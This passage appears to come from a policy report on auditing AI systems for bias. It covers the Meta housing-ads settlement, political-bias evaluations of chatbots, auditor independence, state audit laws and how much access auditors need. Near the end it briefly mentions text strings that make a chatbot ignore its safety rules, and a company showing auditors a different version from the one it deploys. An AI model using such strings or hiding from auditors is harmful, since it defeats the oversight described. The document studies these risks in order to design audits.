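A legislature can set a number, such as a minimum impact ratio. Everyone then knows in advance what passes, and an auditor can check compliance without making many judgments. The main weakness is that the number doesn't reflect why results differ between groups, so the easiest way for a company to comply may be to adjust scores by group.

Another option is to require disclosure without setting a threshold, as New York City does for hiring tools. The city did not have to defend a contested threshold, and a rejected applicant, a customer or a regulator can apply their own standard to the published figures. But the law requires no action after a bad result. Lawmakers also still have to choose a definition of bias, because if they require only selection rates, readers can't check the system against other definitions.

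A law can instead require companies to search for a less discriminatory alternative, the third step of a disparate-impact case. Suppose a vendor trains 200 versions of a screener, using different data and settings, and tests each on workers whose performance it already knows. These three stand out:

| Version | Correct predictions | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 80% | 0.70 |
| Alternative 1 | 80% | 0.82 |
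| Alternative 2 | 78% | 0.90 |

The best argument for this duty is that it targets harm that serves no purpose. The vendor would have trouble justifying the current version, because Alternative 1 is just as accurate and rejects fewer women. The duty also doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which gap is acceptable.

Alternative 2, the fairer but less accurate version, is hard to judge. Title VII requires an alternative to serve the business equally well, which would seem to exclude a less accurate version, though a difference of two percentage points could be due to chance. A company also decides how many versions to test. It could stop after ten, and no search can prove that a fairer version doesn't exist. If one version stands out among 200, its good ratio may be partly due to chance, so the vendor should test it again on new data. Critics who object to any choice made with race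 or sex in mind would also object to choosing a version on this basis.

Finally, a law can set a standard for the company's process, for example by requiring it to follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Under the framework's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), a company assigns responsibility for risks, describes the system and whom it affects, tests it, and acts on what it finds. The same procedure can apply to a lending model and a chatbot, and it covers decisions made before there is a product to test. But NIST lets each organization decide how much risk is acceptable, so a company could complete every step, document a large disparity and keep the product as it is.

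Legislators can combine these approaches, and probably should for hiring software. They could use a numerical screen to identify tools that need a closer look, then require an employer whose tool does badly to show that it measures what the job requires and that the employer searched for a fairer one. Title VII already works roughly this way, except that the process begins only when someone sues or a regulator investigates.

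### The Meta settlement

The most detailed numerical standard the federal government has applied to an algorithm came from a lawsuit over housing advertisements on Facebook. According to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*, the Department of Housing and Urban Development opened the case with a complaint in August 2018. The Justice Department sued Facebook's owner, Meta, under the Fair Housing Act in June 2022, alleging disparate treatment and disparate impact.

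An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, and Meta's software then decides which members of that audience see the ad. The government alleged that the software relied partly on users' race and sex when predicting who would find an ad relevant. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled within days. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Justice Department's web page *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* For housing ads, Meta also agreed to stop using a tool that found people who "look like" an advertiser's existing audience, and to build what it called the Variance Reduction System, which checks who has seen an ad so far and adjusts its later delivery.

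The settlement's measure compares two audiences for each ad. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's choices, with more weight for people who saw more ads of any kind in the previous 30 days. The actual audience is the people who saw the ad, with each view counted separately. The variance is the share of views that would have to move from one group to another to make the two audiences match. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience and receive 42% of the views, the variance for sex is 8%. Statisticians call this measure the earth mover's distance.

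This is a form of the equal-selection standard, since it requires the software to show an ad to each group in proportion to the group's share of the eligible audience. It uses the advertiser's audience as the benchmark and so avoids the question of who is qualified. If an advertiser targets a mostly White area and the ad reaches a similarly White audience, the variance is zero.

Meta had to keep the variance low for only a certain share of ads, and that share rose in three stages during 2023. In a letter to the court that January, the Justice Department (2023) set out the shares required to stay within variances of 10% and 5%. The table shows the first and final targets for ads with more than 1,000 views, and the results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

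| Ads within the limit | Target, April 2023 | Target, December 2023 onward | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target, but about one ad in seven still had a variance above 10% for race. Meta could therefore meet every target while some ads reached a badly skewed audience. The two sides had negotiated the targets, and the Fair Housing Act contains no such numbers, so an ad could exceed the limit without breaking the law.

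Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked the results as an outside reviewer. Meta had proposed the firm and the Justice Department had consented. Every four months Meta sent in a compliance report, and Guidehouse recalculated the figures from per-ad totals that Meta supplied. Its results matched Meta's to one decimal place. Guidehouse could not see data on individual users, so it invented 10 million users and 10,000 ads to test the earlier steps of Meta's calculation.

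Those tests covered some weaknesses in the measurement. Meta does not record users' race, so it estimated race from surnames and neighborhoods. It also added random noise to protect privacy. Guidehouse found that the results changed with the probability Meta required before assigning someone to a racial group, though it considered Meta's cutoff of 50% reasonable. Meta also left out views by people whose race it could not estimate. When Guidehouse counted every ad with a serious data problem as a failure, Meta still passed. The narrowest margin was for race among ads with at least 300 views, where 83.0% met the 10% limit against a target of 80.1%.

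Guidehouse's task was to check the agreed measure, but critics have challenged the measure itself. Upturn (2025), a nonprofit that studies technology and civil rights, pointed out that the measure counts views instead of people. If Meta shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the views are evenly split and the variance can be zero, though the ad has reached 100 times as many men as women. Upturn also objected that nothing stops the total number of views from falling, so Meta could make an ad's audience more balanced without showing the ad to more women. Upturn had no figures on how often either happens, but the definition permits both. Counting the different people in each group who saw an ad would have fixed the first problem.

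Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) described the first successful verification, in July 2023, as an important step toward fairness. Meta later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse, the latest covering the summer of 2024. The court-ordered term ended on June 27, 2026, so the settlement no longer requires Meta to meet the targets or send reports to a reviewer.

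The settlement enforced a standard fairly well while it lasted. Meta had definite targets to meet, and the Justice Department could take disputes over information to a judge. The results can't show whether more Black families or single women found homes, because neither the targets nor Guidehouse's reports covered what people did after seeing an ad.

### Measuring political even-handedness

Political bias in a chatbot is harder to define, because there is no eligible audience or arrest record to compare its answers with. Under memo M-26-04, federal agencies buying a language model can ask how it scored on tests for bias. OpenAI and Anthropic each published such a test in late 2025, but they used different baselines.

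OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. The company wrote five questions for each topic, from different political perspectives ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another OpenAI model graded each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, by looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political language
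- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The company judged answers against its own published rules for how its models should behave. It also wrote example answers to illustrate those rules, and even these did not score zero for bias.

OpenAI found little bias in its models' answers to neutral questions and a moderate amount in their answers to emotionally charged ones. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30% better than earlier ones. Strongly liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly conservative ones did, but this could partly reflect the wording of the questions. One liberal question mentions "racist border militarization", while its conservative counterpart includes the claim that the country "is being invaded", and it is hard to show that the two are equally provocative.

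OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show signs of political bias. The estimate counts answers about recipes and computer code, and OpenAI acknowledged that the low rate partly reflects how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. It is therefore weak evidence of how often ChatGPT's political answers are biased.

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) judged each model by comparing its answers with each other instead of with an ideal answer. Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. A pair might ask for persuasive essays for opposing positions. A model lost points for even-handedness if, for example, it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Anthropic separately measured how often models mentioned opposing views and how often they refused.

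| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The developers have since replaced these models, but the method's weaknesses still matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main grader, so it graded its own answers as well as its competitors'. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the same pairs, and the two agreed 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement in a similar exercise with human graders. Agreement doesn't prove that the models are right, since both may have learned similar assumptions. They disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

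The comparison between companies is also imperfect. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's standing instructions, which told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran without any. Gemini still came first, so the missing instructions may not explain GPT-5's lower score. Anthropic acknowledged that other measures might give very different results and there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

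A regulator could ask the public to judge bias instead of relying on the companies' definitions. Harrison (2025) reports on a study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers. Because members of both parties perceived it, the result is hard to dismiss as partisan resentment. But people can perceive an accurate answer as slanted, and the political center differs between Texas and Sweden. A model adjusted to seem neutral to American voters this year might also seem biased to them after the next election.

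Equal treatment, Anthropic's baseline, doesn't depend on finding the center, but it works better for some questions than for others. A model can make a serious case for each side on whether to raise the minimum wage, but it would mislead its users if it gave equal support to both answers on whether vaccines cause autism. Anthropic also wants its models to be accurate, and President Trump's July 2025 order requires models bought by the government to be both truthful and neutral. To apply both requirements, someone has to decide which questions have a factual answer and which are matters of opinion, and people with opposing politics often disagree about which are which.

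## Who should audit, and who should pay and check the auditor

Even a precise standard leaves the auditor with choices. In a hiring audit, the auditor has to decide which months of data to use, how to treat applicants who did not state their race, and whether a ratio of 0.79 based on 30 people is worth mentioning. An auditor who wants to please the company can make each of these choices in the company's favor without falsifying any numbers. A government that requires audits therefore has to decide who does them, who pays the auditor, and who checks the auditor's work.

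### Four possible auditors

The company that builds or uses a system knows it best. Its staff can test every version before release, at little extra cost, and can fix a fault the same week. But they report to managers who want to sell the product, and the company decides whether anyone else sees the results. Eightfold's favorable comparison of its hiring software with nine language models may be accurate, but Eightfold chose the competitors and the measure, and it would have had little reason to publish an unfavorable result.

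A private auditor can look at confidential material, learn from one client what to check at the next, and bring skills that a small vendor lacks. New York City's hiring law relies on private auditors, as financial auditing does. But the client chooses and pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. The auditor knows that a client who dislikes the report can hire someone else next year.

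Supporters of private auditing reply that auditors have reputations to protect. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 article by Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI laws, gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and then collapsed. The example also counts against the argument, because Andersen had an enormous reputation to lose and approved the books anyway.

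A government body doesn't depend on the company's fees. It can compel companies to take part, give them all the same test and act on the results. Its conflicts of interest are mostly political. After the administration changed in 2025, for example, the White House budget office dropped its requirement to test for demographic bias. An agency may also grow too close to the companies it examines, or be unable to match the salaries they offer skilled testers.

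Outside researchers and journalists can start an audit without anyone's permission. ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS and the Gender Shades project both examined products whose makers had not asked for an audit. But outsiders usually can't see inside a system, and a company can cut off the access they have. They also have an incentive to find problems, since a reporter who finds nothing wrong may have no story, and a researcher may have trouble publishing the result. Publishing the data reduces this problem by letting others check the work, which they can't do with a confidential report to a client. Barenstein found the mistake in ProPublica's date cutoff because ProPublica had released its data.

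### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the plant's air and water pollution and sent the readings to the state regulator, which could close plants that broke the limits.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system made four changes:

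1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant no longer chose one.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant. The fee was high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements.
3. Engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeated ones.

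Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where an auditor would put an invented number to make it look plausible.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly for the plants in the new one. Incompetence is therefore an unlikely explanation for the false reports, because the same firms could evidently measure pollution properly when they had a reason to.

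The plants also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction. This shows that more honest audit reports can change what companies do, at least where a regulator can punish them.

The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so a legislature that copied only the central pool, or only the repeated measurements, could not count on the same result.

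### How far the result carries over to AI

A vendor that hires its own bias auditor has the same power over that auditor as a Gujarat plant had over the auditor it hired. It may have more, because a bias audit leaves more room for judgment than measuring emissions from a chimney.

Repeating an audit should be cheaper for software than for a plant. An engineer had to travel to the plant and set up equipment, while a second auditor could rerun the first one's calculations in an afternoon if the vendor had kept the data and the audited version of the model. Even infrequent checks can deter falsification. If a regulator repeats one audit in five at random, an auditor who falsifies five audits has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of being caught at least once.

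Other conditions would be harder to reproduce. Gujarat had numerical limits on pollution, so the researchers could tell exactly when a report was false. But two honest bias auditors may get different results because they chose different prompts or treated missing data differently. A regulator could still catch invented figures, but it would have to specify the method before it could catch an auditor who chose a slanted one.

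Random assignment also requires interchangeable auditors. Measuring smoke takes similar skills at most plants, but an auditor who understands résumé screeners may know little about lending models, and very few people can test the most advanced language models. A regulator could assign auditors at random within a specialty, but if the specialty had only two audit firms, both would soon know every client.

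Finally, the Gujarat plants had a regulator to fear, and the vendor of a hiring tool may not.

A central pool might also address part of the Chamber of Commerce's complaint about cost. A legislature could charge vendors by the number of applicants their tools screen, so that start-ups would pay little and the largest vendors would pay most of the cost. Federal officials have come closest to making auditors independent of the companies they audit in the Meta settlement, which had Meta propose the reviewer but required the Justice Department's consent.

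### NIST's tests of face recognition

The government can also do the testing itself, as NIST has long done for face recognition. A developer signs an agreement and sends NIST compiled software that follows a published format. NIST runs it on its own computers, using photographs the developer has never seen, and publishes the results under the developer's name. The test is free, and because NIST doesn't ask for source code or training data, a developer reveals few secrets by taking part.

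The best-known results on bias come from *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, a December 2019 report by the NIST researchers Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people, drawn from visa and immigration applications, border crossings and police files.

They looked mainly at false positives, in which the software decides that photographs of two different people show the same person. When algorithms compared one photograph with another, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and Black faces as for White ones, depending on the algorithm. If a system wrongly matched one pair of White faces in 10,000, a hundredfold difference would mean one wrong match in 100 pairs for the other group. False positives were also more common for women than for men. Differences between groups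 were much smaller for false negatives, in which the software fails to recognize that two photographs show the same person.

Developers have long since replaced that software, but the wide variation in gaps between developers is still useful for designing an audit regime. Some algorithms from Asian countries showed no such difference between Asian and White faces, and a few of the most accurate algorithms for searching large collections had no detectable racial gap in false positives. Buyers could therefore see that a less discriminatory alternative existed, which an auditor who examines one vendor at a time can't show them.

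NIST has kept the program open to new algorithms and in 2023 renamed it the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. It reports error rates for each algorithm by sex, age and region of birth. It also summarizes unequal treatment in one figure, the false positive rate of the worst-affected group divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. Suppose the rates for three groups are 1, 1 and 8 per 100,000. The geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 1 × 8, which is 2, so the summary figure is 8 ÷ 2, or 4. If the developer halved every group's false positive rate, the algorithm would be more accurate but the figure would still be 4.

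A mandate would have to close two gaps in the program. The first is that developers take part voluntarily, and Amazon, whose face recognition service had police customers, did not submit it for the 2019 study. The second is that the software a developer submits may differ from what it sells. A laboratory test also does not cover how customers use the software, and that use caused much of the harm at Rite Aid.

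### Why hiring tools and chatbots are harder to test centrally

Face recognition is unusually easy for a government laboratory like NIST to test. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and NIST knows the right answer for each pair. The government already held millions of suitable photographs, along with each person's sex and age and often their race or country of birth. The software also does one job in much the same way for every customer.

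A résumé has no right answer to test a hiring tool against, since nobody finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. NIST could collect records of the people employers hired, but those people are not typical of all applicants. Customers also configure hiring tools differently, as in the Workday case, so NIST would have to decide which settings to test.

NIST could still do part of the work. It could write a large set of fictitious résumés, keep them secret, and run the same paired test on every vendor's product. The results would show which tools react to names or other signs of race, and using a common test would stop vendors from choosing the one on which they look best. Employers would still have to supply the selection rates among real applicants.

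Chatbots are harder still to test, because they have many uses and developers update them often. If a fixed set of test questions leaked, it could end up in the next model's training data. A federal office that scored chatbots' answers for bias would also face the political objection that critics raised in 2023, which doesn't arise when NIST counts mismatched photographs.

### The Illinois audit requirement

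In 2026, state legislators began writing rules for AI auditors, but mostly for those who audit safety. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6. The act made Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

The requirement applies to developers of frontier models, meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028, a year after most of the act takes effect. Only the attorney general can enforce the requirement, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. For the smallest company covered, $1 million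 is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

The act covers safety and does not set up a bias audit. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) describes a law about "catastrophic-risk assessment", cybersecurity, internal governance and the reporting of critical safety incidents. The auditor does not have to examine whether a model gives women worse career advice than men.

The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. The law specifies subjects that the framework must cover, but the developer writes it, so a company that promises less may find the audit easier to pass. The AFL-CIO made a similar complaint in 2023 about certificates that show only that a company followed guidelines it wrote itself.

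The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. The developer still selects and pays the auditor, so the fee apparently doesn't count as a financial interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Publication might help outsiders notice a weak audit, but it is only a modest substitute for Gujarat's repeated measurements.

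### California's two laws on auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. The two laws regulate auditors, in the expectation that other laws or customers will create work for them. Neither law requires a company to have an audit, and SB 813 states this expressly, although *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to "California's new audit requirements".

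SB 813 creates a state-approved class of auditor called an independent verification organization. By January 1, 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for approving these organizations and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts, a sound method for assessing risk and a way to manage conflicts of interest. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an auditor accept payment from the company it audits at "reasonable market rates" but forbids any fee that depends on the result.

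That rule stops a company from tying the auditor's fee to a good result, but the auditor still has a conflict of interest because the company can hire someone else next time. SB 813 does not provide for random assignment, a central pool or routine repeat audits, all of which the Gujarat researchers introduced.

Earlier versions of the bill gave developers much more legal protection. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces the changes. At first, a developer whose model had a certificate from an approved private body would have had a defense against lawsuits for personal injury or property damage. Legislators weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a plaintiff could try to rebut, and later removed the presumption too. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. Removing the protection was probably wise, because it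 would have given companies a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and the state had not yet written any criteria for certifiers.

The legislature also dropped a plan for the state to write its own standards for AI systems, so California will approve auditors before it has settled what they should measure. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a new commission would have published minimum standards, based on legal requirements, and advanced ones for systems that went well beyond them. Under the enacted law, the agency will instead consult working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and then report to the legislature.

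AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors, and from January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This is narrower than the Transparency Coalition's description of the law as a ban on unregistered people conducting any AI audit. Journalists and academics who test a chatbot on their own initiative should not have to register, because the law defines an auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party.

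The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains the most detailed independence rules of any of the 2026 measures:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment relationship with the client that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count.
- An auditor may not evaluate its own work, such as a system it helped to design.
- Nobody may work on the audit of a company where, in the previous 12 months, they had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
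- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the client while working on its audit.

An earlier version would also have banned auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. Without that ban, an auditor can hope for a job offer the week after signing a favorable report, as long as neither side discusses a job beforehand.

The credential requirements are much less demanding than the independence rules. Applicants must list any certifications they hold, but they don't need any. They must describe their procedures and the standards they use, and ensure that each audit team collectively has the necessary skills. There is no exam, and the registry must carry a notice that registration isn't a state endorsement. Licensed accountants can meet the law's independence and reporting rules by following their profession's own rules.

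Under AB 1405, clients receive a report that covers the results, possible remedies and any gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, but no one is required to publish it. The agency can investigate reports of misconduct, remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to correct the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general. The law sets no fine of its own. Investigations depend on someone noticing and reporting a bad audit, and most of the people who see the audit will work for the auditor or the client. The law helps by protecting auditors' employees who report violations.

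The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that supervision would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier version of the bill. If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover $5 million, each would owe $100,000 a year, which could drive out small firms and university groups. The state could use general tax revenue to keep the fees lower.

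Neither California law mentions bias. The chapter that SB 813 creates has "Safety" in its title, but the text refers to risks in general, so an approved organization could examine bias if the agency's criteria allowed it. If another state law required companies to have controls against discrimination, an audit of those controls would fall under AB 1405's registry. But because AB 1405 focuses on controls, it is unclear whether someone who only calculates impact ratios would have to register.

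### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026. Its four parts are technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the company's board. Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and leaves room for federal legislation later. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance presented the accord as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

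The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House announced several. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by December 31 each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its safety controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and by the same date the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

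The deadlines are in an odd order, because the auditors will start a month before the standards they might check are due. A company could use that month to get an outside auditor's advice on the standards, but the auditor would later be judging rules it had helped write. To prevent this kind of conflict, California's registry law bars auditors from evaluating their own work.

The published commitments cover safety but not discrimination. The companies' 2023 promises to the Biden White House included testing for bias but did not provide for an outside auditor to check them. The Trump administration has therefore obtained the outside auditors that NTIA recommended in 2024, but for safety rather than discrimination, and no law requires the audits.

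| Measure | Subject | Is an audit compulsory? | Key date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety | Yes, for large frontier developers | Audits from January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | Mainly safety | No | Criteria by January 2028 | Suspension or loss of approval |
| California AB 1405 | Safety or bias, depending on the law behind the audit | No | Registration from January 2029 | Removal from the registry, referral to the attorney general |
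| White House accord | Safety | No, six companies promised one | Auditors hired by December 31, 2026 | None; the accord is voluntary |

### Whether there is a profession to do the work

*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) objects that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist". BSA, the software trade group, made a milder version of this point about AB 1405, telling the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee that the audit industry was still developing and that audits were costly. The Center for Democracy and Technology favors outside scrutiny but shares some of the concern. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build tests that measure what assessors want to measure.

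An early mandate could also entrench weak auditors. Once they have clients, consultants who have simply added "AI audit" to their list of services will have an interest in keeping standards low enough to meet.

One reply is that a profession is already forming. BABL AI, a company that performs such audits, supported AB 1405 and pointed to the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. Its chief executive, Shea Brown, is a founding member of the association, and the company stands to gain from both the association and the law. The association was also set up by auditors themselves and isn't a licensing board. Standards bodies have made some progress too, publishing ISO/IEC 42006 in 2025, an international standard for organizations that certify companies' systems for managing AI. But it covers audits of how a company manages AI, and an auditor can meet it without knowing how to detect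 a racial gap in a model's answers.

Supporters can also argue that few people will train for a job that no law or customer requires. Illinois left about 18 months between the signing and the first audits, which gives auditors time to hire and practice. Virginia's legislature took a slower route and told a state commission to study how to license AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027. A study costs little and may prevent mistakes, but it won't produce auditors by itself.

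The objection is much weaker for hiring tools than for frontier models. Checking an impact ratio takes ordinary statistics, and industrial psychologists have spent decades testing whether employment exams predict performance at work. A legislature could define a hiring audit that existing professionals can do, with a statistician to compare selection rates and a psychologist to examine the evidence that the tool is relevant to the job. No comparable group has decades of experience judging whether a company has adequately protected the public from a catastrophe that has never happened. Legislators have nonetheless started with audits of frontier models, for which qualified people are hardest to find.

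## What access an auditor needs

Even a well-qualified, independent auditor can examine only what the company lets her see. The company might give her only a login for submitting test résumés, or it might also give her the records of everyone an employer has rejected. Each kind of access lets her answer a different question about bias and places a different burden on the company, so an audit law has to specify which kinds she gets.

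### Six kinds of access

Suppose a hospital chain uses a vendor's software to decide which applicants to interview as ward managers. The software sorts each applicant into a junior or senior pool, assigns a score between 0 and 1, and recommends an interview if the score is above 0.5. An auditor wants to know whether the software disadvantages women.

If the auditor sees only outputs, she can run a paired test with men's and women's names to see whether the software reacts to a sign of the applicant's sex. She can also test the effect of a two-year employment gap, but only if she thinks of it. She can't tell whether a rejection came from the sorting or the scoring.

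The vendor might also show the auditor the scores, or, for a language model, the probabilities it assigns to each possible answer. She can then check whether the software leans toward one sex even when its decisions don't differ. Suppose a résumé scores 0.58 with a man's name and 0.53 with a woman's. Both applicants get an interview at the current cutoff, but if the chain raises it to 0.55 for a popular post, only the man gets one.

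An auditor who has a résumé screener's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can study how it processes a résumé. She could remove the names from résumés and check whether the screener's internal activity still reveals the applicant's sex. If it does, she would need further tests, because a model can contain information that it doesn't use. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar test for a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If a second program can't tell from the chatbot's internal activity whether the user is liberal or conservative, that is stronger evidence of equal treatment than a set of sample answers.

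Training data and documents help explain where a bias came from and whether the vendor could have avoided it. The auditor might learn that the vendor trained the software on the chain's past promotions, which went mostly to men. She might also learn that the vendor built and then dropped a version that ignored employment gaps. That version could be the less discriminatory alternative in a disparate-impact case, and she could not find it by querying the released software.

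Cen and Alur give an example of a design choice that an auditor might have questioned. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like", which amplified emotional posts. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. But an auditor can't establish from documents alone how a finished system behaves, because developers can train very different models from the same data.

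Staff can explain in interviews why the vendor dropped the fairer version. Perhaps it was less accurate, or nobody compared the results for men and women. Their answers may bear on intent, which a disparate-treatment claim requires, but the auditor should check them against the documents.

Finally, the auditor can combine records of real use with each applicant's sex to count how many women the software recommended and how many got interviews. Of the six kinds of evidence, only this one lets her calculate an impact ratio for the chain's actual applicants. She might also discover that recruiters read only the first 20 profiles, so women ranked lower get no interview even if the software recommended them. The chain holds these records, so even complete access to the vendor's model wouldn't give her the selection rates.

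### Whether access to outputs is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Besides the general limits of output tests, they point out that it doesn't let auditors examine a system's parts separately, gives them unreliable explanations of its decisions, and reveals little about how to fix a fault. They want auditors to have white-box access to the model, along with "outside-the-box" access to code, data, documents and internal test results. They also criticize Google for telling the European Union in 2021, without evidence, that there would always be better ways, such as input/output auditing, to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code.

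Cen and Alur call black-box access "minimally necessary", meaning that an auditor should never have less but may need more. Their main argument is that querying the finished model produces evidence about the system people will face, while the data and code are only what it is built from. An auditor can also try situations that haven't yet arisen, reuse the test after the developer redesigns the model, and do all this without learning many trade secrets. Testing human recruiters the same way would mean gathering everyone involved in hiring and watching them judge sample applications, and they could easily hide their real preferences.

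The two papers agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Both say that an auditor can't tell from outputs whether a developer followed good practice. Cen and Alur also cite Casper and colleagues in saying that deeper access can be more informative about how to correct a problem. Casper and colleagues want documents in addition to tests of the system.

Cen and Alur differ from Casper and colleagues mainly on how much access auditors should routinely get. Cen and Alur think access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, because an audit procedure meant for many systems can't be tailored to each one. They would start with the legal question and ask what evidence it requires. To compare selection rates, an auditor needs a realistic set of applicants but perhaps only black-box access to the system. Casper and colleagues would give auditors more access when more scrutiny is wanted,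 and would have them disclose what access they had so readers can interpret the result.

The disagreement arises partly because the two papers focus on different failures. Much of Casper and colleagues' evidence concerns rare failures, such as an odd string of text that makes a chatbot ignore its safety rules, and an auditor can search for those far more efficiently with the model's weights than without them. A gap in selection rates is an average over many ordinary applicants, so an auditor can measure it without seeing inside the model. Cen and Alur's argument is therefore stronger for detecting a disparity in a hiring tool, while Casper and colleagues' is stronger for explaining one or for examining a general chatbot. Neither paper treats records of real applicants as a separate kind of access, although a disparate-impact case usually starts with those records.

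Cen and Alur add that the burden of proof affects what companies hand over, since a company that must prove its compliance has a reason to supply whatever would convince the auditor. Whoever bears the burden, a company could show the auditor a different version of the system from the one it deploys, so audits need a way to confirm that the two match.

### What outside assessors get

Most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Developers that give more access usually do so through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that competition has made companies more secretive about their data and models, although some, such as DeepSeek, release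 at least part of this material.

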